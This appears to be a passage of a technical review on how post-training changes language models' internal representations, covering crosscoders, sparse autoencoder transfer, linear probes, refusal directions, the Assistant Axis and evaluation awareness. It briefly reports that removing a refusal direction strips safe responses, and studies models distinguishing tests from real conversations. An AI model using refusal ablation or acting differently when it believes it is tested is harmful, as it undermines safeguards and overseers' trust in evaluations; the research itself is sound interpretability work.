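It is less certain how much of the collapse is due to post-training in general. Olmo 3's post-training included training data for both benchmarks. The pretrained checkpoint also seems to come from before the late stage of base training that added instruction data, so some of the shortening may have happened during that stage. All the lengths are upper limits, so there may be a shorter program for the base model that nobody has found.

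### The power-law objection

If pretraining supplies nearly all of a skill, performance should level off after a few examples. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Scale AI tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of math, coding, instruction following or questions that require several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

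P = a · D^(1/b)

For Llama 3 8B on math, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the formula gives an accuracy of 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, the full training set. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09, compared with 1.03 for coding. The math curve can't hold indefinitely, since it would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples, but it shows no early plateau.

In an analysis of wrong answers, formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

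The same researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and another on 1,000 math examples. The chat-trained copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the math-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the chat-trained copy's answers on 84% of the problems and the math-trained copy's on less than 1%. This considerably weakens the evidence from URIAL, because its high-scoring answers were also judged by OpenAI models.

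The power law is compatible with the short programs because it describes how many examples a particular SFT recipe needs, while the programs show how few bits are enough by any method. A skill could improve slowly with more examples even though a short program for most of it exists. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also define program length relative to a target score, so the last few points can require far more bits than the first. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

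The power law contradicts the original hypothesis for math and multi-step questions, if the hypothesis means that a handful of examples is enough to bring out everything a model can do. The evidence does not contradict the version based on program length, partly because that version is a weaker claim. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for a change to count as superficial. Without such a threshold, it is hard to see what result would refute the claim. Neither side's evidence settles whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that the base model lacked.

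### What matching outputs leave open

The power-law researchers also tested models on news events from after their pretraining data ended. They put a description of each event in the prompt and asked a question that required one inference from the description. The base model answered 34% correctly, and a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71%. Fine-tuning had taught the model nothing about these events, so it must have improved how the model used what it read. We can't tell from the answers alone whether it did so by changing the model's representations or its readout.

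Agreement between two models' outputs is no more informative about their internals. A base model with URIAL and a chat model can get similar ratings on a first reply, but the base model gets its style from examples earlier in the prompt, while the chat model has it in its weights. The difference showed up in the second turn of MT-Bench and would not have been visible in a benchmark of single questions.

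In theory, a strict enough comparison of outputs can limit how much two models' representations could differ. Nielsen and colleagues, who proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar final vectors, also constructed a different distance between output distributions that does provide such a limit when it is small. Accuracy, word overlap and a shared top token are far cruder measures than either KL divergence or this distance.

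Program length also doesn't show how the internal representations changed. Post-training could have produced the 500-fold reduction in Olmo 3's program length by adding new features, by making old features active in more situations, or by changing how later layers use them.

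## Feature dictionaries trained on both models

Researchers train a crosscoder on the base and post-trained models together to find out whether post-training adds features. The first large crosscoder classified about 99% of its features as shared. Later work found that crosscoders can label old features as new and miss features that are new.

### How a crosscoder sorts features

Both models read the same text x, and at one layer they produce the vectors h_base(x) and h_chat(x). For each feature j, the crosscoder computes a single activation from the two vectors:

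f_j(x) = ReLU( e_j,base · h_base(x) + e_j,chat · h_chat(x) + b_j )

The e vectors and b_j are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's vector from the active features, using a separate direction d_j for each model:

ĥ_base(x) = Σ f_j(x) · d_j,base + c_base

ĥ_chat(x) = Σ f_j(x) · d_j,chat + c_chat

The constants c are also learned. Because the two models share one activation per feature, a crosscoder treats a feature as the same in both if it is active on the same texts, even if its directions differ. Training minimizes

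‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j · ( ‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖ )

The first two terms measure the reconstruction error. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps the number of active features small. Here ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction.

The penalty adds the two lengths, which favors features that have zero length in one model much more strongly than measuring the two directions as one long vector would. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Removing the base direction lowers the sum by 0.1, from 1.1 to 1, but it would lower the length of the combined vector by only 0.005, from 1.005 to 1.

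Researchers then sort the features by their relative norm difference:

Δ_j = ½ · ( 1 + ( ‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖ ) / max( ‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖ ) )

Δ is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. So a chat-only feature can have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

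In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and the rest shared. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the post-trained model uses those concepts in a new way. They described the results as very preliminary and could not immediately interpret most model-specific features.

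An open replication used a crosscoder with 16,384 features, trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Judged by norm, about 225 features were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The vast majority of shared features again had closely aligned directions. Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-specific and 98 base-specific features in the same crosscoder, presumably because they used different cutoffs.

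Other Anthropic results gave some reason to doubt that the model-specific features were specific to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. The two models had nearly equal numbers of these features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts in both. These similarities would be unlikely if post-training were deleting one set of concepts and adding another.

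### Why the counts mislead

Minder and colleagues trained a larger crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features, which they call latents. They classified 3,176 latents as chat-only using the relative norm difference. Most of these were not specific to the chat model but appeared to be because of the L1 penalty.

One way it misleads is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes a vector of length a to a model's activations. The crosscoder learns a length b that minimizes (a − b)² + λb, which gives b = a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature with true lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets learned lengths of 0.8 and 0. Its norm difference is 1, although the base model has the feature too. The feature's contribution to the base model's activations becomes part of the crosscoder's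 reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling. Suppose a concept is active in both models on exactly the same texts. The crosscoder could represent it with one shared latent, at a penalty of f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together, at a penalty of f · ‖d_base‖ + f · ‖d_chat‖. The penalties are equal and both options reconstruct the vectors equally well, so training can produce either. If it produces the pair, the shared concept looks like one deletion and one addition.

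In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but apply them to different texts. This would also help explain why Anthropic's models had equal numbers of model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the equal numbers in simulated data by giving two models the same features but making them active at different times.

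### Testing a single latent

To find out whether the base model really lacks a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues use a method they call latent scaling. They look for the multiple of the latent's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimizes Σ ‖ β · f_j(x) · d_j,chat − h_base(x) ‖²

They compute β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the base model has little of the latent, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To identify the cause of a false result, they compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, which reveals decoupling, and for its error, which reveals shrinkage. They call a chat-only latent chat-specific if the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and the error ratio is below 0.2.

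Latent 14350 responds to false statements by the user. In an example from *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), it activates at about 48 on "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" and at zero when "Texas" is replaced with "Paris". Its norm difference is 0.930, so its base direction is 14% as long as its chat direction. Its error ratio of −0.01 shows no sign of shrinkage, and its reconstruction ratio of 0.33 is low enough to pass.

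A ratio of 0.33 is still some way from zero, so "chat-specific" is best understood as a matter of degree. In a simplified case where a concept is either present at a fixed strength or absent, β equals that strength times the share of the latent's active texts on which the concept is present. The base model might therefore represent false statements a third as strongly as the chat model does, or just as strongly but on only a third of these texts. The latent's direction might also overlap with those of other features.

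### A dictionary without the penalty

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n token positions, training keeps only the 100n activations that are largest after each is scaled by the summed lengths of its latent's two directions, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the main cause of shrinkage, because training no longer penalizes the length of the base direction. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of latents takes up two of the limited places where one shared latent would take up one.

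With BatchTopK, only 134 of the 73,728 latents (about 0.2%) were chat-only, five were base-only, and 62,373 (85%) were shared. The remaining 15% belonged to none of these groups. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, counting a latent as false if its overall ratio ν was above 0.6. Two of these pairs consist of a post-trained model and a further-trained version of it.

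| Models compared | New latents by norm, L1 | Of these, false | New latents by norm, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

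These small numbers depend on the cutoff. If we ignore the norms, 301 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma have ν below 0.2, 979 have ν below 0.4, and 2,035, or nearly 3% of the dictionary, have ν below 0.6. No natural gap separates the latents that belong to the chat model from those it shares with the base model, so quoting a single percentage of new features makes little sense.

A latent also counts as "shared" if its vectors in the two models have similar lengths, even if they point in different directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and chat vectors, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues left the shared latents largely unexplored, although these probably capture some of the changes from post-training.

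### What the chat-specific latents respond to

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder mostly correspond to features of a conversation that affect how an assistant should respond. One is active when the user asks for a summary, another when a request leaves out necessary information, and another after a joke. A latent for the limits of the model's knowledge responds to a question about the current gold price but not to one about what determines the price. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and about a quarter as strongly to "When are people scared?".

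Several latents relate to specific aspects of refusal. Latent 70149 is active for "How to build a bomb?" but not for a hostile remark about French people, while latent 20384 shows the opposite pattern. Latent 38009 becomes active after the model has refused.

Minder and colleagues tested whether these latents affect behavior by adding the latents' directions to the chat model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?". With latent 70149, the model began by declining to give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With latent 20384, added at five times its highest normal activation, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times, it then talked about making cheese anyway. The latents can evidently trigger the opening of a refusal, but other parts of the model can override it.

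### How much of the behavior the latents explain

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between the two models the crosscoder captures. Using 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model, they modified the base model's middle-layer activations and ran them through the chat model's remaining layers. They then computed the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the ordinary chat model. A smaller divergence means the modification supplied more of what the base model's activations lacked.

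Replacing the crosscoder's entire reconstruction of the base activations with its reconstruction of the chat activations reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine scored tokens (the second to the tenth).

They then tested smaller groups of latents. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm differences from the BatchTopK crosscoder, to match the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, and added the chat contributions of either the top or the bottom half. Over the first nine tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. About 2% of the dictionary therefore accounts for most of what the crosscoder captures about how responses begin. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half when latents were ranked by norm difference, but it nearly matched BatchTopK when they were ranked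 by latent scaling.

A crosscoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, so Minder and colleagues also tested the part it leaves out. They kept the reconstruction of the base activations and added only the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than the chat reconstruction had. Over the first nine tokens, it left more than twice as much divergence as the chat reconstruction. The dictionary thus captures the difference between the models fairly well at the start of a response, but over a full response it misses at least as much of the difference as it captures. The two reductions can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are nonlinear. The missing part may not consist of the same kinds of features in the same proportions.

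The 59% also refers only to the difference that the middle layer's activations carry. The hybrid always uses the chat model's later layers, even when its activations come unmodified from the base model, so post-training's changes to those layers are present in every test. If post-training mostly changed how the later layers use an existing feature, the experiment would miss it.

Much of the difference is at the chat template's special tokens. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on these tokens. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at template positions and the base model's everywhere else, the result was as close to the chat model as with the top half of the latents, or slightly closer. The template's markers have little function in a base model, which helps explain why a chat model would need some new features. Some of the chat-specific latents may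 therefore represent the format of a conversation more than what the assistant does in it.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

Dumas and colleagues tried a simpler method, training an ordinary sparse dictionary on the difference between the chat and base models' activations, h_chat(x) − h_base(x). In the same kind of patching test on Gemma 2 2B, this dictionary recovered 88% of the KL gap over full responses, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The dictionary's reconstruction error recovered only 30%.

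The difference dictionary also found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. When only latents with a ratio ν below 0.3 or 0.6 were used, the difference dictionary recovered 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder recovered 10% to 20%. A larger number of latents can't fully explain the advantage. Dumas and colleagues trained a difference dictionary with 2,304 latents, and it still recovered 82% of the gap when they used all of them.

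This is good evidence that 134 is too low a count of what changed in Gemma. It is weaker evidence about the proportion of features that survived, because anything the two models represent identically cancels out in the subtraction. All of the difference dictionary's latents are used to represent changes, so it will find many changes whether post-training altered 1% of the model's features or 30%.

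Activations can also change without the model learning a new concept. If both models have the same direction for "this statement is false" but the chat model activates it more strongly on a user's message, subtracting one model's activations from the other's leaves exactly that direction.

### New features, or old ones at new times

Similarly, if post-training makes an old direction active on users' messages too, a crosscoder latent that is active only on those messages would look entirely new. Latent scaling wouldn't correct this, because the formula for β depends only on texts where the latent is active, and the base model doesn't use the direction on those texts. Even an ideal crosscoder would have a separate chat-only latent for the new uses. Minder and colleagues say a significant limitation is that the method can't distinguish new latents from old ones with new activation patterns.

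They found that none of the 134 chat-only latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a shared or base-only latent. This counts against the idea that all of them are old directions in new contexts, because we would expect a higher similarity if the same direction also had a latent for its old uses. But a chat-only latent could still be a mixture of several old directions, which this check would not detect.

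We can test more directly whether the chat model reuses old features by applying a dictionary trained only on the base model to it. If the chat model relies on many new directions, the dictionary should reconstruct its activations poorly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues ran this test with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the standard kind of sparse dictionary, in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They replaced the middle-layer activations of Mistral-7B's chat version with a base SAE's reconstructions. The model then predicted ordinary text almost as well as it did with reconstructions from an SAE trained on its own activations.

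The same held for a small Qwen model but not for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights. Kissane and colleagues also had to exclude tokens with abnormally large activations, because the dictionaries failed badly on them. These tokens made up less than 1% of the total, and most were start-of-text markers and line breaks.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) extended the test to six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at three depths, measuring the share of variance that a base dictionary left unexplained. Switching from general text to chat text increased this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. The increase was very small for the Qwen models, perhaps because their base training included many conversations.

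A dictionary might transfer successfully only because the two models' activations are nearly identical. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens on which the models' vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation had 30% to 70% as much squared error as using the base activation in its place. Features active in both models made up 10% to 50% of those active in either. If each model had 100 active features, they would share about 18 to 67. The dictionary's features therefore still applied to the chat model, but a different set was active on the same text.

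They then looked at refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a refusal direction from the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. From the base dictionary, they chose the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate this direction. Removing the approximation from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, roughly the same as removing the real direction. Adding the approximation made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time.

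When Galichin and colleagues instead chose the 64 features using the base model's activations, only five were the same. An approximation built from the new set induced almost no refusals. In this model, then, refusal depends heavily on features that the base model has but doesn't use for harmful requests.

The conclusion that post-training recombines existing concepts and doesn't create new ones is stronger than the experiment can support. The best approximation of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real one, which leaves about three quarters of the real direction's squared length unexplained. Some of that remainder could come from new features. A dictionary trained on the base model has no entry for a feature that exists only in the chat model, so that feature can appear only as error.

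Minder and colleagues classified several refusal latents in the same pair of models as chat-specific. This can be reconciled with the previous finding if post-training made existing harm-related concepts active for users' requests. In that case, post-training mainly changed when these concepts activate, and changed the content of the model's representations less.

Reuse may also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of models that write text by gradually filling in masked words, tests dictionaries trained on the base version of Dream-7B on its instruction-tuned version. The dictionaries transfer well at five of the six layers tested but clearly worse at the deepest one. Most crosscoder studies use only a middle layer, so they could easily underestimate the changes close to the output.

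### Why the search favors shared features

A dictionary has far fewer entries than a model has features, so training leaves most features out. In a crosscoder, this puts features that exist in only one model at a disadvantage. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. Training will favor it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone, even though the second latent reduces the chat model's error more. A high proportion of shared latents is therefore partly a result of how crosscoders are trained.

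Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this competition also explains why model-specific features respond to so many unrelated contexts. A feature that helps with only one model must be active more often to be worth learning, so training tends to merge several concepts into one feature. In a simulation, the problem appeared when the dictionary was about as small as the true set of features and disappeared when the dictionary was much larger. In real models, they reduced it by designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and giving those a lower penalty. Most of the remaining model-specific features then had a single clear meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behavior.

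Removing the bias can bring back the earlier errors. When Minder and colleagues used BatchTopK to select the active latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but more of them showed decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific ones did not increase.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a stricter design, called a dedicated feature crosscoder, that divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A has no direction in B, so training doesn't reward it for also describing B. In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, this design found more of the concepts unique to one model, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for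 safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two real models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which do not share pretraining. The dedicated crosscoder found several Qwen features for narratives favorable to the Chinese government and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen features. These results show that a standard crosscoder can miss real differences, but not how common new features are after post-training. They fixed the number of features reserved for each model before training the crosscoder (5% in their main example), so that number is not an estimate of how many features are unique to each model.

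The bias probably matters most when post-training changes something narrow. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders struggle in such cases, and they add a loss term that prioritizes directions that differ between the models. They tested it on ten models deliberately trained to have a specific quirk, such as believing a false fact or keeping a word secret. The new crosscoder reliably found latents that caused the trained behavior. It outperformed methods based on ordinary sparse dictionaries but only matched methods that use no sparse dictionary.

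In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite the transfer of sparse dictionaries as evidence that post-training mostly selects among characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They also warn that if features learned in pretraining are easier to interpret than those learned in post-training, researchers will mostly find the reused ones (a streetlight effect).

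The evidence for that worry is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't interpret most of their model-specific features, as the streetlight effect would predict, but the L1 penalty may have produced many of those features. Minder and colleagues used a language model to score how well a short description of each latent predicted when it was active. In the L1 crosscoder, the false chat-only latents scored worst, while the genuine ones scored about as well as those in the BatchTopK crosscoder. A chat-specific feature therefore seems reasonably easy to interpret once a dictionary has isolated it. The streetlight effect could still apply to whatever remains in the reconstruction error, which has no features to interpret.

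## Concepts that linear probes find before and after post-training

Researchers can use a probe to test for a single concept, such as truth, harm or party politics. A probe fitted on a base model usually still works on the post-trained version. This is limited evidence that the representation is unchanged, because a probe measures only one component of each vector.

### What it means for a probe to transfer

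A linear probe scores a representation h as w · h + b. To test whether a probe still works after post-training, researchers fit w and b on the base model's activations for labeled examples, then apply them unchanged to the post-trained model's activations at the same layer. They usually measure success by the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

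In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) ran this test for harmful requests. Tsatsos trained probes in four base models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, a question about killing a Python process counts as safe. Tsatsos then applied each probe to the developer's chat version of the model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from the same base by SFT. Every model read the prompts as raw text, without a chat template. The probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 in the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 in the chat and reasoning models.

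Over the same training, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. A rotation of this size makes a probe only slightly worse at separating the two classes. If the classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ still measures cos θ of the distance between their centers. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to about 0.90.

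Part of a rotation may have no effect on the probe, since a change perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w leaves the score the same. If training added a vector to a representation h that was as long as h and perpendicular to both h and w, the cosine between the old and new representations would be 0.71, but the score would not change. In the reasoning models, the base probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a freshly trained probe achieved, more than one would predict from the angles alone.

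The AUC also ignores any shift that affects all scores equally. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. They ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well in both, so the scores had moved relative to the probe's fixed threshold.

A probe may also succeed by detecting particular words. On XSTest, a classifier given only the prompt text reached an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes. But on a second set of prompts, the classifier reached 0.64 and the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.67. A probe that mostly detects words should transfer between any two models that represent the same words, whether or not they share a concept of harm.

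Even when a model does represent a concept, the best direction for detecting it may not be the best one for changing the model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detection with steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. They tested a family of directions in three instruction-tuned models:

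w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average vectors and Σ is the covariance within each class. When λ is very large, w_λ points along Δμ. When λ is small, w_λ gives less weight to components that vary widely among examples of the same class, which helps to tell the classes apart. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

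Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes between these three models, which come from different developers and don't share pretraining. With a linear map fitted on neutral text, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Since probes transfer this way even between unrelated models, their transfer between a base model and its own chat version is expected. Because those two models share pretraining, they still use nearly the same coordinates, so the probe works without a map.

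The result also depends on where researchers apply the probe. Laubrock found that probes change little at the words of a text but more at the position where the model forms its answer.

### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

Du and colleagues studied how post-training affects where a model stores knowledge, how it represents truth, how it refuses, and how confident it is. They mainly compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their official Instruct versions and with versions trained by SFT alone.

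To locate knowledge, they asked each model to label statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" as true or false. They copied one internal state at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured how far the answer moved toward "true". States at the subject, the object and the last token had the most influence. For Llama, the base and Instruct models' maps of influential locations correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

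Those correlations somewhat overstate the agreement. Before computing them, Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range to zero, which makes many locations match because they have little effect in either model. A single location's influence could still differ between the models by up to half of the scale.

Du and colleagues also copied states between the base and post-trained models. The post-trained models could nearly always use the base models' states, but the base models often couldn't use the post-trained models' states. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old knowledge representations and develops new ones. Most of the statements were simple facts about cities, numbers or Spanish words, which the base models presumably knew already, so the new representations are more likely to be new encodings of known facts than new knowledge.

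Truth carried over best from the base model to the post-trained model. For simple statements with a one-word answer, post-training preserved both the truth direction and its effect on the output. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the Llama base model classified the Instruct model's representations about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Adding the base model's truth direction to the Instruct model's activations changed answers between "true" and "false" about as much as adding the Instruct model's own direction did. The two effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect.

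Refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction, as Galichin and colleagues did for Gemma, and added it to the model's activations while the model processed harmless requests. If the direction controls refusal, adding it should make the model refuse those requests.

| Model | Refusals, no steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
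| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base direction had little effect in most of the models, and in the Llama family it had a very low cosine similarity with the post-trained directions. In the SFT-only model, however, the base direction caused refusals more often than in the base model (59%), perhaps because SFT alone had left the model very prone to refusing. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also reports that refusal directions move away from the base model's, and that how they move depends on the training objective.

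The low cosine for Llama partly reflects how Du and colleagues measured it. They gave the base model a plain layout with the labels "User" and "Assistant", and the post-trained models their official chat templates. They then chose the most effective token position for each model, the fourth from the end in the base model and the last in the Instruct model. Tsatsos gave the same two models identical raw text and measured a rotation of only 24° (a cosine of about 0.91) between their directions for unsafe prompts. The two studies also used different prompts and scaling, so we can't attribute the whole gap to format. But in Qwen and Gemma, Du and colleagues used the same layer and position in both versions, and the base direction still worked poorly.

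These results suggest that the base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but that this distinction does not control refusal the way it does after post-training. Galichin and colleagues' dictionary results for Gemma also suggest this.

To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which make a model's output probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token ranks first. They picked the ten clearest examples in each model's last layer, and eight to ten of these were the same before and after post-training. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence. But they identified and compared the neurons by their weights alone. The same neurons could be much more active after post-training, which could still explain the difference.

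Linear directions for broad distinctions generally seem to survive post-training. In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a linear probe classified the type of task an instruction called for with over 98% accuracy, and the task types were separable in both base and post-trained models.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the character a model is playing, rather than a property of the text such as truth or harm. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. Three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role from each model.

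Another language model judged whether each response stayed in character. Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations from the responses that did, giving one or two vectors per role, depending on how fully the model had adopted it. They then computed the principal components of these vectors, the directions along which the roles differ most. The first component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along this component were very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

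The models' ordinary answers were close to the consultant end of the first component but near the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for answers in which the model fully played a role. The axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in the middle layer of each model.

To find out whether post-training creates this structure, the researchers repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and obtained nearly identical components. Anthropic, where several of them work, says the axes look very similar before and after post-training. But in this test the base model only read responses that the post-trained model had written in character. The result shows that a base model distinguishes a consultant's prose from a ghost's in much the same way as a chat model,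 as we might expect, since it was trained on both kinds of text. It doesn't show which character the base model would adopt by itself.

Lu and colleagues took the Assistant axis from post-trained Gemma and Llama models and added it to the activations of base models while they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end made the base models describe therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less often. The models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. This suggests that the direction represents helpful people in a base model and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. The results fit the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training mostly selects among characters from pretraining.

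Steering the post-trained models away from the Assistant end of the axis made them more willing to adopt other identities. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally identified itself as Qwen, but with steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues also kept the models from falling below a minimum position on the axis, which reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% with no loss on capability benchmarks.

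A model's position along the axis also depends on the conversation. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it during therapy-like talks and discussions about the nature of AI. The Assistant direction may therefore come largely from pretraining, with post-training and the conversation determining the model's position along it.

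### Telling a test from a conversation

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models distinguish tests from ordinary conversations by comparing the base, SFT, DPO and final reasoning versions of Olmo 3 at two sizes. For each version, they computed a mean-difference direction from 16 pairs of prompts that were alike except that one mentioned a real user and the other an evaluator. They then checked whether this direction separated real users' messages from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

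The base models already separated the two better than chance at their best layers. SFT strengthened the separation considerably, and later stages changed it little. The directions from the three post-trained stages were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 (about 44°) in the 7B model and 0.83 (about 34°) in the 32B model.

The chat format may account for some of the jump at SFT. Heidari and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the chat template, which is much less common in a base model's training than in a post-trained model's. But the instruction data in Olmo 3's base training may have helped the base model recognize tests. The benchmark questions and user messages also differ in topic, style and length. Matched pairs reduce the influence of these differences on the direction, but the final scores can still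 reflect them.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model found at least weak signs of it in 0.9% of the 32B base model's answers, 3.4% after SFT and 6.1% in the reasoning version. The probe barely predicted which answers these were. Its scores correlated below 0.19 with the judge's, and random directions did about as well in most models.

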